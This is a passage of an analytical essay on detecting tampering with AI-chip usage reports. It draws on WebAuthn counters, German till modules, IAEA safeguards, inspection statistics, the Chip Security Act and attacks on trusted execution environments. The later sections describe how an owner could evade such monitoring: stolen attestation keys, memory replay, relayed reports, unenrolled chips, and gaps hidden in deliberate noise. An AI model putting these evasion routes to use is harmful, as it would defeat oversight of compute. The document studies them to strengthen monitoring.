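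A counter can jump after a power cut, leaving a gap where no report ever existed. A TrInc record with the signed pair (1,200, 1,206) would prove that no reports were numbered 1,201 to 1,205, so the overseer would not need to ask for them.

How much an unfilled gap proves depends largely on the chip's design. If old reports are stored only on the owner's disks, the owner can always blame a disk failure. A chip could instead keep its own copies in protected storage, where a year of hourly reports at 500 bytes each would take up about 4.4 megabytes. An owner whose network had failed could then supply the missing reports later, and one who could not would have to explain why the protected storage had failed as well.

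### Login counters in security keys

Websites have used counters in signed messages for years. WebAuthn is the standard for logging in with a security key, a small device that signs a challenge from the website. Each signed reply includes a signature counter meant to reveal a cloned key.

According to *Web Authentication* (2026), the current text of the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, a security key raises its counter by some positive amount at each login, and the website stores the latest value. If a new value is not higher than the stored one, the key may have been cloned, it may be faulty, or the website may have processed two logins in the wrong order. Keys without a counter always send zero, so the check does not apply when both values are zero.

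Suppose an attacker copies a key when its counter stands at 100 and returns the original to its owner.

| Who logs in | Value sent | Value the website holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 101 | 100 | Accepted |
| Owner | 102 | 101 | Accepted |
| Attacker | 101 | 102 | Mismatch |
| Attacker, second try | 102 | 102 | Mismatch |
| Attacker, third try | 103 | 102 | Accepted |
| Owner | 103 | 103 | Mismatch |

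The last mismatch comes from the genuine key. W3C states that a mismatch does not indicate whether the clone or the original produced the current login. Rejecting a single login also doesn't keep the attacker out, since in the table the attacker got in on the third try. ImperialViolet's blog post *Signature counters* (2023) argues that any website that uses the counter must lock the account and investigate after a mismatch.

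The website must also avoid replacing its stored value with a lower one. Firstyear (2021), in a message to the group that maintains the standard, quoted the wording of the time, which called a mismatch "a signal" of possible cloning for websites to include in their risk scoring and left each site to decide whether to store the new value. Firstyear was concerned that some sites would store a counter that had gone backwards. If the stored value becomes zero, a clone that always sends zero will never fail the check again. An overseer of AI chips should likewise keep the highest value it has received, even if a lower one arrives later.

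In practice the counter has achieved little. ImperialViolet reports that sites that do check it treat a mismatch as a temporary fault, and the blog's author has never heard of it catching an attack. In *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*, a discussion among people working on the standard, one participant thought that telling a processing-order problem from a clone or a fault "could well be impossible". In January 2026 Miller, who maintains a WebAuthn software library, doubted that any website meaningfully enforces the check and asked whether the standard should keep it. Passkeys synchronised between devices have no counter, because all the devices would have to agree on its value.

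The WebAuthn experience applies only partly to AI chips. A WebAuthn counter can rise by any amount, and many keys use one counter for every website, so a skipped number isn't evidence of a problem. The cloning it guards against is also rare and expensive, whereas the owner of an AI chip already has the chip and may have a strong motive. But the standard treats a value that fails to rise as a reason to investigate, and that applies equally to a chip's reports. The investigation has to examine evidence other than the counter.

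### Cash registers in Germany

German tax law requires most electronic cash registers to have a certified security module that numbers and signs each sale. *Neufassung des Anwendungserlasses zu § 146a AO* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2023), a finance ministry decree that took effect in January 2024, sets out how the numbers work.

The module gives each sale a transaction number and keeps a signature counter, which rises by one with every signature. An ordinary sale has one signature at the start and one at the end. If sale 501 uses signatures 1,001 and 1,002, sale 502 uses 1,003 and 1,004, provided the sales do not overlap. If a shopkeeper deletes all the records of sale 502, the transaction numbers have a gap. If the shopkeeper deletes only the closing record, which contains the final amount, transaction number 502 remains but signature 1,004 is missing. The business therefore has to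 archive the record of every step.

A single till's receipts can have harmless gaps in their numbering, because several connected tills may share a module. Its receipts might be numbered 501, 504 and 509, with the numbers in between used by the other tills. An inspector has to check the records of the whole group before calling a number missing.

The decree also allows the till to keep running if only the module fails. The business must document when and why the failure happened and repair the module without delay. It must also show the failure on receipts, where a missing transaction number is enough.

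Sales made during such a failure get no numbers, so the sequence continues afterwards without a gap. The evidence of the failure is in the business's log and its customers' receipts. An AI chip that kept working while its reporting module was broken would also leave an unbroken sequence, but no customer would have a receipt.

The authorities can punish a business for failing to record its sales properly or to protect the records. A gap is a reason to look for such a failure, but the decree does not treat it as an offence in itself. German law also allows tax officials to visit a business without notice during working hours to examine its tills, according to the technical guideline for the modules from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2018).

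BSI told the German parliament that officials can check the signed records for completeness during these visits. They can also make test purchases and see whether the till recorded them. Test purchases are useful because a sale that nobody enters gets no number and so leaves no gap in the sequence. According to *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung*, an article in a German professional journal, failing to enter sales is probably the simplest and most common form of till fraud, and technology cannot prevent it.

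### Interrupted records in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to deal with gaps that involve states and may be deliberate. Its inspectors measure a stock of nuclear material, then seal the container or install a camera so they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit. The agency calls the result continuity of knowledge.

If a seal breaks or a camera stops, the agency loses continuity of knowledge for that material. It measures the material again instead of relying on the earlier measurement, but does not conclude that any was taken. For material that is hard to remeasure, such as spent fuel in closed casks, the agency prefers two independent devices that are unlikely to fail together.

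From February 2021, cameras at some Iranian sites kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and offered to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. This left a gap in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring that the recordings could have filled later. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and the gap from then on can't be filled because there are no recordings.

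The agency has since reported that it has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and cannot restore it. Inspectors can weigh the uranium at a declared site, but no measurement there can establish how many centrifuges Iran built elsewhere while the cameras were off.

A chip's cumulative meter serves the same purpose as the second weighing, since the overseer can read it after the gap and recover the total. But the IAEA's inspectors weigh uranium with instruments they trust, whereas the owner has had the meter for the whole gap.

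## False alarms and the response to a gap

An overseer can't judge how suspicious a gap is without knowing how often gaps occur when no one is cheating. If it watches thousands of chips, it will see innocent gaps every month and have to choose which gaps to investigate.

### How often honest chips fail

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a system of more than 600 petaflops with NVIDIA A40, A100 and H100 chips. The most vulnerable hardware component was the GPU System Processor, a small processor inside the GPU that takes over management work from the driver. GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. By emulating larger systems, the study estimated that operators would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures.

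A cluster that has to keep 10,000 chips at work needs 500 to 2,000 spares. Its overseer would regularly see chips stop reporting while they were repaired and spares took their place. Running the reporting software on the system processor would also put it on the GPU's most failure-prone part.

An error doesn't always break a sequence of reports. On Delta, errors in NVLink, the connection between GPUs, did not always end the user's job, which the study attributes to the link's ability to detect errors and retry. A failed switch, however, can lose reports from working chips. The overseer therefore needs to know the rate of restarts and lost reports.

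If one chip restarts unexpectedly every *T* hours on average, 10,000 chips will restart 10,000 × 720 / *T* times in a 30-day month. The table shows the result for three illustrative values of *T*, assuming that each restart keeps a chip off for two hours.

| Average time between restarts of one chip | Restarts a month | Chips that restart at least once | Hourly reports not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
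| 50,000 hours | 144 | 143 | 288 |
| 10,000 hours | 720 | 695 | 1,440 |
| 2,000 hours | 3,600 | 3,023 | 7,200 |

The 10,000 chips should send 7.2 million hourly reports a month, and even in the last row only 0.1% fail to arrive. But an overseer that investigated every chip with a missing report would be investigating 30% of an honest cluster.

The overseer can explain most of these absences itself, because a chip that was off resumes with the next number and a higher boot count. Restarts also come in groups. If a server with eight GPUs loses power, all eight restart, so the 720 restarts in the middle row could come from only 90 server failures.

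### Why most chips with a gap are honest

Suppose, for illustration, that owners have tampered with 10 of the 10,000 chips to hide work, and that in one month 2% of the honest chips and 90% of the tampered ones show a gap the overseer cannot explain. The overseer then flags about 200 of the 9,990 honest chips and 9 of the 10 tampered ones, so about 4% of the flagged chips are tampered.

In general, if *b* is the share of chips with which someone has tampered, *d* the chance that a tampered chip shows a particular sign, and *h* the chance that an honest chip shows it, then the share of tampered chips among those with the sign is

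*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*h*).

A regression, in which a chip reports a lower value than before, is much stronger evidence of tampering than a gap. Suppose half of the tampered chips show a regression, which is fewer than show a gap, but only 1 in 100,000 honest chips does. The overseer should then expect regressions from 5 tampered chips and 0.1 honest ones, so about 98% of the chips it flags would be tampered.

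The overseer does not know how many chips are tampered, so it should check how much the answer depends on that number.

| Tampered chips in 10,000 | Share tampered among chips with a gap | Share tampered among chips with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 83% |
| 10 | 4% | 98% |
| 100 | 31% | 99.8% |

The figures for regressions assume that the designer has made regressions very rare in honest chips. If a meter restarts from its last hourly save after a power cut, honest chips will regress regularly. If 1% of honest chips regressed, the overseer would flag 100 of them along with the 5 tampered ones, and a regression would be little better evidence of tampering than a gap.

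Reducing gaps among honest chips improves the evidence far more than catching more of the tampered chips. If every tampered chip showed a gap, the share of flagged chips that had been tampered with would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. If the share of honest chips with gaps fell from 2% to 0.1%, perhaps because chips kept their own copies of old reports, the tampered share of flagged chips would rise to 47%.

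Waiting for a second gap also helps. If gaps in different months were independent, 4 honest chips and 8 tampered chips would have gaps in both of two months, so two-thirds of the chips with repeated gaps would be tampered. In practice the share would be lower, because an honest chip that loses reports in March to a loose cable will probably lose them in April too.

### Choosing 30 chips to inspect

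Although only 4% of the flagged chips are tampered, inspecting a few of them is worthwhile. If inspectors choose 30 of the 209 at random, the chance that they miss all nine tampered chips is

(179 × 178 × … × 171) / (209 × 208 × … × 201) ≈ 0.24,

so they find at least one about 76% of the time. Thirty chips chosen from all 10,000 would include a tampered one only about 3% of the time. Sixty inspections of flagged chips would raise the chance to 96%, as long as inspectors always recognise a tampered chip. If they recognise only half of those they examine, 30 inspections succeed about half the time.

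Inspectors may prefer to examine whole racks, because travelling between buildings and opening cabinets takes time. Suppose the flagged chips sit in 21 racks, with about ten in each. The odds of finding a tampered chip then depend on how the tampered chips are spread across the racks.

| How inspectors choose 30 chips | Nine tampered chips in nine racks | Nine tampered chips in one rack |
|---|---|---|
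| At random from all flagged chips | 76% | 76% |
| All flagged chips in three random racks | 83% | 14% |
| At least one from every rack | about 75% | about 94% |

An owner who knew that inspectors picked only three racks would put all the tampered chips in one rack. Taking at least one chip from every rack prevents this trick, and has almost no downside when the tampered chips are spread out.

Honest gaps cluster as well. If two switch failures caused 160 of the 200 honest gaps, the chips behind each switch will be missing reports for the same hours. Setting those chips aside leaves 49, of which nine are tampered, and inspecting 30 of them would almost certainly find at least one of the nine. But an owner who knew this rule could tamper during a switch failure, or cause one, so some inspections should go to chips whose gaps have an apparent explanation.

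The dates of gaps can also help detect tampering. Two hundred honest gaps in a month average nearly seven a day. If the owner tampered with nine chips on one night, that day would have about 16. If gaps were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more on only about one day in 700. Real outages make such days much more common, so the overseer should look for an outage first.

### Grace periods, missing reports and refused licences

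A grace period gives an owner time to fill a gap before the overseer acts. Suppose honest owners can fill half of their 200 gaps within a day and 90% within a week, while the owners of tampered chips never fill theirs. After a day, 8% of the chips with open gaps are tampered, and after a week, 31%. But waiting also delays the response to tampering, and a chip running continuously can use up all of Petrie's example licence in a week.

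How long an overseer should wait also depends on how many chips have stopped reporting at once. The overseer could allow a fixed amount of unreported time, say 10,000 chip-hours. The owner would then have about 48 hours if 209 chips stopped reporting, but only one hour if 10,000 did. Under this rule the overseer can be patient about a single failed card, but would call within the hour if a whole data centre stopped reporting.

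The easiest step is to ask for the missing reports and a new one, because this needs no visit. If the owner blames a power cut, every chip on the same supply should have a boot count at least one higher than before the cut. Records from the electricity supplier or network provider are better evidence of an outage than the owner's logs.

The next step is an inspection. Inspectors can confirm that the chip is there, send it a nonce in person, look for signs of tampering and test its meter against a known amount of work. They should give little or no notice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that owners who are warned can move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrive.

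Refusing a licence stops a chip when its current allowance runs out. Refusing licences to all 209 flagged chips would stop 200 honest chips and nine tampered ones, or about 22 honest chips for each tampered one. That makes sense only if letting a tampered chip continue does more than about 22 times as much harm as halting an honest one. For regressions, refusal would stop one honest chip for every 50 tampered ones, so it is much easier to justify.

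A regulator could issue flagged chips with smaller licences, each lasting a day instead of a week, as a step between inspecting the chips and refusing to license them. This suits Petrie's designs in which the chip sends a nonce with each request, but in his design with fuses, daily licences would use up 100 spare fuses in little more than three months.

Obstructing inspections is a separate reason to act. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, on a no-sale list after inspectors could not access some shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He also said that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department had already added Megaspeed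 to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both measures limit future purchases, but they do not stop chips that a company already has, as refusing a licence to run them would.

### Hiding a signal in deliberate noise

An owner can easily create gaps by unplugging network cables. If it raises the share of its untampered chips with gaps from 2% to 20%, the overseer flags about 2,007 chips, of which nine are tampered. Inspecting 30 of the flagged chips at random then finds a tampered one only about 13% of the time. Getting back to 76% would take about 290 inspections.

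The overseer can measure this noise, though. If 10,000 chips each had an independent 2% chance of a gap in a given month, the monthly total would rarely fall outside about 160 to 240. Real outages widen that range, but a site with 2,000 gaps month after month has either a very bad network or an owner who wants the gaps. The overseer doesn't have to decide which, because it can set a limit on gaps from any cause and respond to a breach with more inspections or smaller licences. The owner then bears the consequences of its own unreliability.

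With a limit of 240, the owner could safely add only about 30 gaps, and the chance of finding a tampered chip in 30 inspections would fall from 76% to about 71%. An owner might instead keep its gap rate high from the start, so that the overseer would come to see that rate as normal. The limit should therefore come from other owners' records or from test sites, not from the owner's own history.

### The Chip Security Act

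The United States Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill on how to respond when nobody can confirm where a chip is. The bill deals with smuggling, so its checks would cover a chip's location and not the amount of work it has done. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country, often through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China.

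*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a version of the Act, dated 28 June, to the House's annual defence bill. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism could be on-site audits, periodic statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, location checks using signals from known servers, or another method the Secretary accepts.

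Within the same year, the Secretary would have to issue a final rule. That rule "may include" a duty to inform the department's Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time, set by the Secretary, to verify or repair the mechanism.

An earlier version, from the House Rules Committee (2025), provided that the Secretary "shall require" licensed exporters to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. This duty was compulsory but covered only positive evidence of a problem. The 2026 text also covers chips that go silent, but it lets the Secretary choose not to impose any reporting duty.

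It is sensible to ask questions when a chip stops reporting, but doing so every time would produce many false alarms. If 2% of a customer's 10,000 chips failed the check each month, the Bureau would receive 200 reports a month about that customer alone. Transformer described the Bureau's resources in 2025 as extremely constrained. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that an earlier committee version of the bill would cost 12 million dollars over 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. Most honest failures would therefore have to be resolved during the repair period, before they reached the Bureau.

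The June text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, and it names kill switches and geofencing as examples of such mechanisms. Neither clause prohibits a manufacturer from building these features, but a regulator could not rely on the Act to demand licences that halt a chip. The Act's penalties would fall on people and companies under existing export law. The Secretary could also verify a chip's location and owner, and keep a record of every exported chip and its user.

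Rehman criticises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 for calling the audits "periodic", which does not guarantee random visits. The June text uses the same word. It also requires mechanisms only as far as they fit the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress, which is weaker than the March requirement of "to the maximum extent practicable".

Industry's main objection is that the mechanisms may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing,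 and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Lau and colleagues report that NVIDIA has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. This evidence does not apply to usage meters, which are a harder problem.

Opponents also argue that the rules would drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, after which foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts. He warns that cost and uncertainty could similarly push buyers of AI chips towards Chinese suppliers. The comparison fits bans on sales better than location checks, which let the sale go ahead. It still has some force, because a customer that had to respond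 to 200 false alarms a month would have a reason to look elsewhere.

The Act is not yet law. It entered the House in May 2025, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November lawmakers circulated revised wording from the Act and several related bills for the final defence bill, so Congress may not vote on the June text. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions. The Senate majority leader called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

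In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, the head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. That estimate is for the whole group of bills. The defence bill also faces disputes over total spending and military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), with little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. On 4 December 2026 The Korea Times still listed the Chip Security Act among the measures before Congress.

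## What an unbroken sequence does not prove

In the example of 10,000 chips, one of the ten tampered chips left no unexplained gap, so inspectors working from a list of gaps would never visit it. Its reports might all have arrived on time, with each number one higher than the last and every hash and signature correct. Such a record makes it unlikely that the owner deleted reports or restored an old state file, but the owner could still have copied the signing key, altered the chip's data while it ran, or done the work where no meter counts it.

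### Stolen signing keys

Anyone who steals a chip's signing key can forge a whole series of reports with believable totals, and no check on the messages alone can distinguish the forgeries from real reports.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that an owner can obtain some of these keys cheaply. They placed a small device between a server's memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. On a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, they recovered the key used for both SGX and TDX attestation, even though the machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign attestations for software that ran without any protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

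The attack equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around 170,000 dollars. The attacker also needs control of the operating system and brief access to the hardware, and an owner has both. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), the attack takes three minutes and the equipment can then be disconnected, so an inspector who arrives a week later may find an ordinary server.

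The vendors do not plan to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for the same reason. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

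Chuang and colleagues' result breaks any scheme in which a program on the server's main processor meters the GPUs and signs the reports. It is only a warning for schemes in which each GPU signs its own reports, because they did not extract a key from a GPU. A data-centre GPU's main memory is inside the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for a device like theirs.

An owner may not need the key to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's server processors that forged them in every one of the researchers' tests.

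Replacing a stolen key helps only if the thief cannot get the new one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. The chips normally derive a new key after a firmware update, which shuts out a thief who has only the old key. A thief with the seed can derive the new key too, so the overseer would have to stop trusting that chip. On Intel's processors, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity, but an owner can repeat the TEE.fail attack afterwards.

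An inspector can catch the forgery by connecting equipment directly to the chip and asking for a new report. The sequence numbers may well match, because the chip could have kept signing hourly reports that the owner threw away. But if the owner has been hiding work, the chip's own total will be higher than the forged one.

### Replaying memory while a program runs

A counter protects saved state when a program loads it, but an attacker may be able to restore old data in working memory without a restart. Suppose a protected program on the server's main processor keeps an AI chip's total cycle count in memory. The total is 2.010 × 10¹⁵ when the chip begins an hour of work at full speed. If the attacker discards that hour's updates, the next report will have the next sequence number, an unchanged boot count, a valid signature and a total of 2.010 × 10¹⁵, so the chip will appear to have been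 idle.

Researchers have demonstrated four attacks that return running memory to an earlier state.

| Attack | Machines affected | What the attacker needs | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (2023) | AMD servers up to third-generation EPYC | Control of the host's software | Microcode update for SEV-SNP on the third generation |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Access to the memory modules and about 10 dollars of equipment | Firmware update that checks the memory at startup |
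| Battering RAM (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | A device in the memory slot, costing about 50 dollars | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX and TDX servers with DDR5 memory | A device in the memory slot, costing under 200 dollars | Out of scope |

CacheWarp made the processor discard recent changes before they reached main memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk calls it the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. BadRAM and Battering RAM made two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker could save old encrypted contents through one address and restore them later. BadRAM set up the duplicate addresses before the machine started, and AMD's update checks for them at startup. Battering RAM created them after that check. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a report of an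 attack with physical access, again offers no mitigation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to the current type of server memory. Its device drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps reading old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the attack took control of a protected virtual machine and forged its attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The device takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed, so slower performance would not reveal it.

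### Why newer processors don't check that memory is fresh

Early SGX processors resisted these attacks by keeping a counter for every small block of protected memory, raising it at each write and including it in the encryption. Old contents then failed the check because they no longer matched the counter. The counters were in ordinary memory, so the processor protected them with further counters, arranged in a tree whose top stayed inside the chip.

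This protection uses a lot of memory and time. A seven-byte counter for every 64-byte block takes up about 11% of the memory it protects, and reading one block can require reading several levels of the tree. Intel first built SGX for personal computers, where the protected area was limited to 512 megabytes according to Chuang and colleagues, or 256 in the earliest versions according to Goodin. Server processors had to protect up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as many blocks as 512 megabytes. If each counter in the tree covers eight below it, that adds about four levels.

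Intel therefore dropped the counters on its servers. It told Goodin that full replay protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. Without a changing counter, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so old contents remain valid. Chuang and colleagues were also able to recognise repeated values and work out the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is currently unrealistic.

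The loss of these checks also weakens counters kept by groups of machines. Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE, one such system, in 2017, when SGX still checked that its memory was fresh. On a newer server, an attacker might roll a helper's stored value back from 8 to 7 while the helper kept running. The group would then have to count that helper as compromised.

A meter that keeps its total inside the AI chip, never in the server's main memory, avoids this problem. Otherwise, inspectors would have to check the memory slots on unannounced visits.

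### Work that the meter does not count

An accurate meter can still miss work if the owner uses one of the bypasses that Petrie identified, such as tampering with the meter's signal wires. The total still rises whenever the meter records something, so the sequence remains in order. To detect the missing work, the overseer would need a measurement that doesn't come from the chip.

Electricity use is an obvious check on the chips' reports. An H100 GPU in a server can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the chips report being idle for most of a month while the site's supply stayed near 7 megawatts, the owner would need to explain the discrepancy.

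The comparison works better for large amounts of hidden work. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, or about 3.2 × 10²² a year. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a year would therefore take at least 3,200 of the 10,000 chips and about 32% of the site's chip power. A model at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take at least 320 chips and about 3% of the power. An overseer would probably notice the larger run, but changes in the weather and the chips' workloads could hide the smaller one. Ten chips would not be noticeable in the electricity records, but they would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

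The electricity figures must come from the supplier or the overseer's own instruments, not from the owner.

### Chips that never enrolled

Unbroken sequences cover only the chips on the overseer's list. The owner can report honestly on all of those chips and do the forbidden work on others.

O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries under export controls, so such chips exist. They might also come from hardware that nobody thought to list. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher restored disabled memory and computing units on a card that NVIDIA sold for mining cryptocurrency, raising its usable memory from 8 gigabytes to 80. The card contains the same silicon as the A100, a data-centre GPU. The claim that it outperforms an A100 rests on one benchmark, and the fast links that large training runs depend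 on were untested or incomplete. The report is weak evidence that anyone could build a large cluster this way, but a list based on sales of data-centre GPUs would leave the card out.

An inventory that starts at the factory can reveal how many chips are not reporting. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and only a few companies design and make them. If the manufacturer has shipped 100,000 chips and 98,000 are reporting, the overseer has 2,000 to trace. Inspectors can also check the chips in a known building against the list. If 1% are unlisted, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a sensible owner would keep unlisted chips in a different building, where only the factory's records, electricity use or an informant would lead inspectors to them.

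Licensing would stop smuggled chips that need a licence, but a mining card or an older GPU without the licensing firmware would work indefinitely.

### Genuine reports from somewhere else

Attestation identifies a device and its software but not where the device is. Chuang and colleagues exploited this with NVIDIA's GPUs, whose attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. They took a valid report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, while the user's work ran without protection.

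Encrypting the connection does not solve the problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented a relay in which the user checks a genuine server but sends data to another machine.

Relaying is less serious for an overseer who tracks individual chips. Each chip has its own key and sequence, so one chip cannot produce reports for two enrolled chips. But a report forwarded from another city would be correct in every detail, and the overseer would learn nothing from it about the machine in the inspected building.

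Blockchain networks that admitted any machine with a valid attestation have already faced this problem. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, finds that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further admission controls or added them. Intel has proposed an endorsement in which a machine's operator signs a statement that it controls the processor, and *TEE Anchor* also relies on endorsement by the operating organisation. These remedies suit a customer who trusts a large cloud company and fears impostors, but they do little for an overseer who suspects the operator.

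The overseer would have to make the endorsement itself by sending inspectors to record each chip's location. Between visits, it could use the timing method that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A signed reply that returns within a millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres of the overseer's server, because nothing travels faster than light and forwarding the message only adds delay. Someone with a stolen key can defeat this check by answering from a computer near the server.

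### How much harder counters make cheating

There is a good argument that counters still make cheating with a stolen key much harder, because the owner can no longer hide work with a single edit. Suppose the forged reports give a total of 2.1 × 10¹⁵ cycles while the chip's own meter stands at 2.6 × 10¹⁵. If a genuine report reaches the overseer, the total jumps by the equivalent of 82 hours of full-speed work, and the report contains the hash of a previous report that the overseer has never seen. The owner must therefore forge every report until the chip is retired, and then make sure that nobody examines it.

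A short program can keep the numbers in forged reports consistent for 10,000 chips without a mistake. It is harder to make them match evidence from outside the reports, such as electricity records and an inspector's own reading of the meter. If nobody collects that evidence, there is nothing outside the reports to check them against.

How hard it is to steal the keys depends on the hardware. Petrie is most concerned about attacks that an owner can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. The Ritual engineer estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, one person could take the keys from 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each in about eight working weeks, which a company or a government could easily manage. Extracting keys from inside the GPUs might take far more skill and destroy some of the chips.

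The argument is much weaker for replayed memory and unmetered work. In both cases the chip has only one history, which includes the false total. Once the owner has erased an hour's work from the total, the chip continues from the lower number, and there is no other version to compare it with. The owner doesn't have to do anything else to keep that hour hidden, but must repeat the attack to hide more work.

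| Method | What the owner must keep up | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | False reports until the chip is retired | An inspector's reading of the chip's own meter |
| Replayed memory | The attack, while the hidden work continues | A search of the memory slots, or electricity records |
| Unmetered work | The bypass, while the hidden work continues | A test of the meter, or electricity records |
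| Unenrolled chip | A secret building and power supply | The factory's inventory |
| Relayed report | A link to the genuine chip | Reply times, or a visit |

Counters also offer less protection against an owner who needs to cheat only briefly. A forgery that would probably fail within five years may last through a three-month training run, and the model will already be trained when an inspector reads the meter.
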